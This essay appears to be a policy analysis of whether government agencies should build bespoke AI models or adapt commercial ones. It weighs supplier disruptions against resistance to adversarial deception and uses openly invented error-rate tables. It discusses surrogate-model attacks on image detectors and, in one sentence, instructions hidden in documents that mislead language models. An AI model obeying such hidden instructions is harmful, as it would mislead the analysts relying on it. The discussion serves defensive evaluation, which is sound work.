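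News broke on 23 June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. One headline, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026), links the loss to the quarrel with the Defense Department, while the headline on another version of the story, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, links it to the White House. Either way, a dispute within the United States cut parts of an intelligence agency off from one of its strongest tools.

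The rest of the Defense Department had a slower version of the same problem. Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, Palantir's targeting and analysis system (Breaking Defense, 2026). Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to replace it, according to Scientific American. But in September, more than six months later, the work was still being moved. Michael told Vincent that about 90% of it had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said relying on one model had been a mistake.

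A bespoke model would have avoided these interruptions, but so would cheaper arrangements. If the agency holds a copy of the weights and has the right to keep using them, the vendor can't switch the model off. That doesn't help if the agency's own government orders it to stop using the model, as the Defense Department did with Claude. A second supplier's model, already installed and tested, covers both cases.

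If an agency expects to lose its supplier once in ten years and needs seven months to move to another, it will be without its preferred model about 6% of the time. With a second supplier ready, the interruption might last days. A bespoke language model would avoid the interruption, but one that always trails the market makes the agency's work worse all the time. Independence is therefore a good reason to buy from several companies and keep an open model in reserve, but a weak reason to train a language model from scratch.

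### A rule based on total error

To decide whether protection from deception justifies a bespoke model, an agency has to weigh mistakes on ordinary inputs against mistakes on inputs that somebody has altered. Let *a* be the share of inputs under attack, *c* the model's error rate on ordinary inputs and *u* its error rate under attack. Its total error is

E = (1 − a)c + au.

Suppose an adapted model gets 5% of ordinary inputs and 60% of attacked inputs wrong, while a bespoke model gets 9% and 40% wrong. If a fraction *a* of all inputs is attacked, the overall error rate is 5 + 55*a* percent for the adapted model and 9 + 31*a* percent for the bespoke one. These rates are equal when 24*a* = 4, so the bespoke model makes fewer errors only if more than about 17% of inputs are attacked.

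| Share of inputs under attack | Total error, adapted | Total error, bespoke |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 10.6% |
| 17% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 21.5% | 18.3% |

The inputs an adversary bothers to alter are usually the ones that matter most. Let *w* be how many times worse a mistake is under attack, Δc the accuracy that the bespoke model gives up on ordinary inputs, and Δu the accuracy it gains under attack. The break-even share is

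a* = Δc / (Δc + wΔu).

With w = 10, this is 4 / (4 + 200), or about 2%. An agency that cares mainly about a few well-hidden targets can therefore justify a bespoke model even if attacks are rare.

The result depends on whether the model stays secret. If there is an even chance that the adversary has stolen the bespoke weights, and a stolen bespoke model does no better under attack than the adapted one, the average gain falls from 20 points to 10. The break-even share then rises from 17% to 29% when all mistakes count equally. If the bespoke model instead deters half the attacks by lowering the adversary's chance of success below its break-even rate, the break-even share falls to about 10%.

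The agency should measure *u* with the best deception available to the adversary, including nets and decoys, because a test that includes only computed attacks will overstate Δu. It also needs to estimate *a*, and the attacks it has noticed are a poor guide because they leave out the ones that worked.

### Three applications

The error rates in this table are also invented, but they follow the pattern of the evidence in earlier sections. The last two columns give the share of inputs that must be under attack before the bespoke model is the better choice.

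| Task | Adapted model's errors (ordinary, attacked) | Bespoke model's errors (ordinary, attacked) | Break-even share | The same, if errors under attack are ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vehicles by radar | 10%, 45% | 11%, 38% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Detecting faked pictures | 10%, 70% | 18%, 45% | 24% | 3% |
| Analysing text in general | 10%, 50% | 25%, 40% | 60% | 13% |

#### A radar vehicle detector

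Radar is the most promising case for a bespoke model, because a model trained from scratch may lose very little accuracy. Its advantage under attack is also modest, since a backbone trained on photographs gives an adversary little help in deceiving radar. If an army disguised half of its launchers in wartime, the adapted detector would miss 27.5% of all launchers and the bespoke one 24.5%. If the agency's radar images include 200 launchers a year, the bespoke detector would find six more of them. If it needs ten extra engineers at $300,000 each a year, finding each additional launcher costs $500,000. That may be a good price in a war, though the agency should compare it with the cost of finding more launchers through extra satellite passes.

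False alarms can change whether a bespoke model is worth it. Suppose the agency scans a million tiles containing ten launchers, five of them disguised, and the bespoke detector raises false alarms on an additional 1% of tiles. Analysts have to check 10,000 more tiles, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each. On average, the detector finds 0.35 more disguised launchers and 0.05 fewer undisguised ones, a net gain of 0.3, so each extra launcher found takes nearly 1,700 hours of checking. An agency should therefore apply the rule separately to missed vehicles and to false alarms, because the two errors do such different amounts of harm.

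If the bespoke detector is more accurate on ordinary images, it is the better choice however rare attacks are, because it also resists deception better. An agency with a large radar archive should probably train one and compare the two, since the computing costs so little.

#### A deepfake detector

Someone who posts a faked picture controls every pixel, so computed attacks remain mostly effective. Public detectors are also easy to get and work well as surrogates. The gain from an unfamiliar model may therefore be larger than for radar. Among pictures that an agency already suspects, the share altered to evade detection could be high. If it were 30%, the adapted detector's total error would be 28% and the bespoke detector's 26%.

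But the bespoke detector can easily lose that lead. Image generators change every few months, and Serrano and colleagues' detectors were already much less accurate on faces from a new collection. If the bespoke detector's ordinary error rises from 18% to 25% because the agency is slow to collect new fakes, the break-even share rises from 24% to 37.5%, and the adapted detector is again the better choice. A small agency team may struggle to keep up with companies that see new fakes every day.

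Secrecy is also harder to maintain here. When a government denounces a picture as a forgery, the forger learns that the picture failed, though not whether a detector or a person caught it. That is more feedback than an army gets when it hides a launcher. The agency would do better to keep using a commercial detector and add a small private one for important pictures, as long as it denounces forgeries sparingly.

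#### A general text analyst

A bespoke language model would make many more ordinary mistakes, and very few documents are written to mislead a model. If 1% of documents are, a mistake on one of them would have to be about 150 times worse than an ordinary mistake for the bespoke model to be the better choice. A mistake about a forged war plan might be that serious, but an agency wouldn't rely on one model's summary of a document like that.

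The table may even make the bespoke model look better than it is. Commercial developers spend heavily on teaching their models to ignore instructions hidden in a document, and an agency would have to repeat that work. Its model could be easier to mislead as well as less capable. These risks, together with a computing bill of at least $65 million, make this the clearest case for adapting a commercial model.

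### Cheaper ways to buy the same protection

Several defences described earlier improve accuracy under attack with a smaller loss than the bespoke model in the first example. The same formula, with w = 1, gives their break-even shares. The tests used different images and attackers, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful.

| Change to the model | Points lost on ordinary inputs | Points gained under attack | Break-even share |
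|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks designed on public models (PubDef, on ImageNet) | 1.8 | 62 | 3% |
| Training several models to fail on different images (DVERGE), attacker uses ordinary surrogates | 3 | 65 | 4% |
| The same, attacker trains copies with the same method | 3 | 32 | 9% |
| Hardening the same group of models, attacker uses ordinary surrogates | 15 | 75 | 17% |
| The bespoke model in the first example | 4 | 20 | 17% |

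PubDef looks like the best value, but perhaps not against a state that trains its own surrogate. The DVERGE figure for an attacker who copies the method is a fairer guide to what an agency might get, and it is still about half the threshold for the bespoke model. Both tests undoubtedly overstate the benefit of the defences in one respect, because the undefended models got every attacked picture wrong. An ordinary detector does better than that against a painted vehicle, so it has less to gain from a defence.

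Some changes don't reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so they are worth making however rare attacks are. Training on imitation nets and branches, as Stein and colleagues did, is one example. Fully retraining a public backbone can also improve both accuracy and resistance to deception if the agency has enough images, although it doesn't reliably remove inherited weaknesses. If a second sensor already covers the same area, comparing the two sensors' results may cost less than any new model.

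An agency can also use a bespoke model only where attacks are likely. Suppose 5% of all images contain a disguised target, and four fifths of those come from the tenth of the territory nearest to known launcher bases. In that tenth, 40% of images contain a disguised target, compared with about 1% elsewhere. With the error rates from the first example, the total error is 7.8% if the agency uses the adapted model everywhere, 10.6% if it uses the bespoke model everywhere, and 7.2% if it uses the bespoke model near the bases and the adapted one elsewhere. The agency would then need a bespoke model for only one kind of target in a few places, and such a model is the easiest kind to train.
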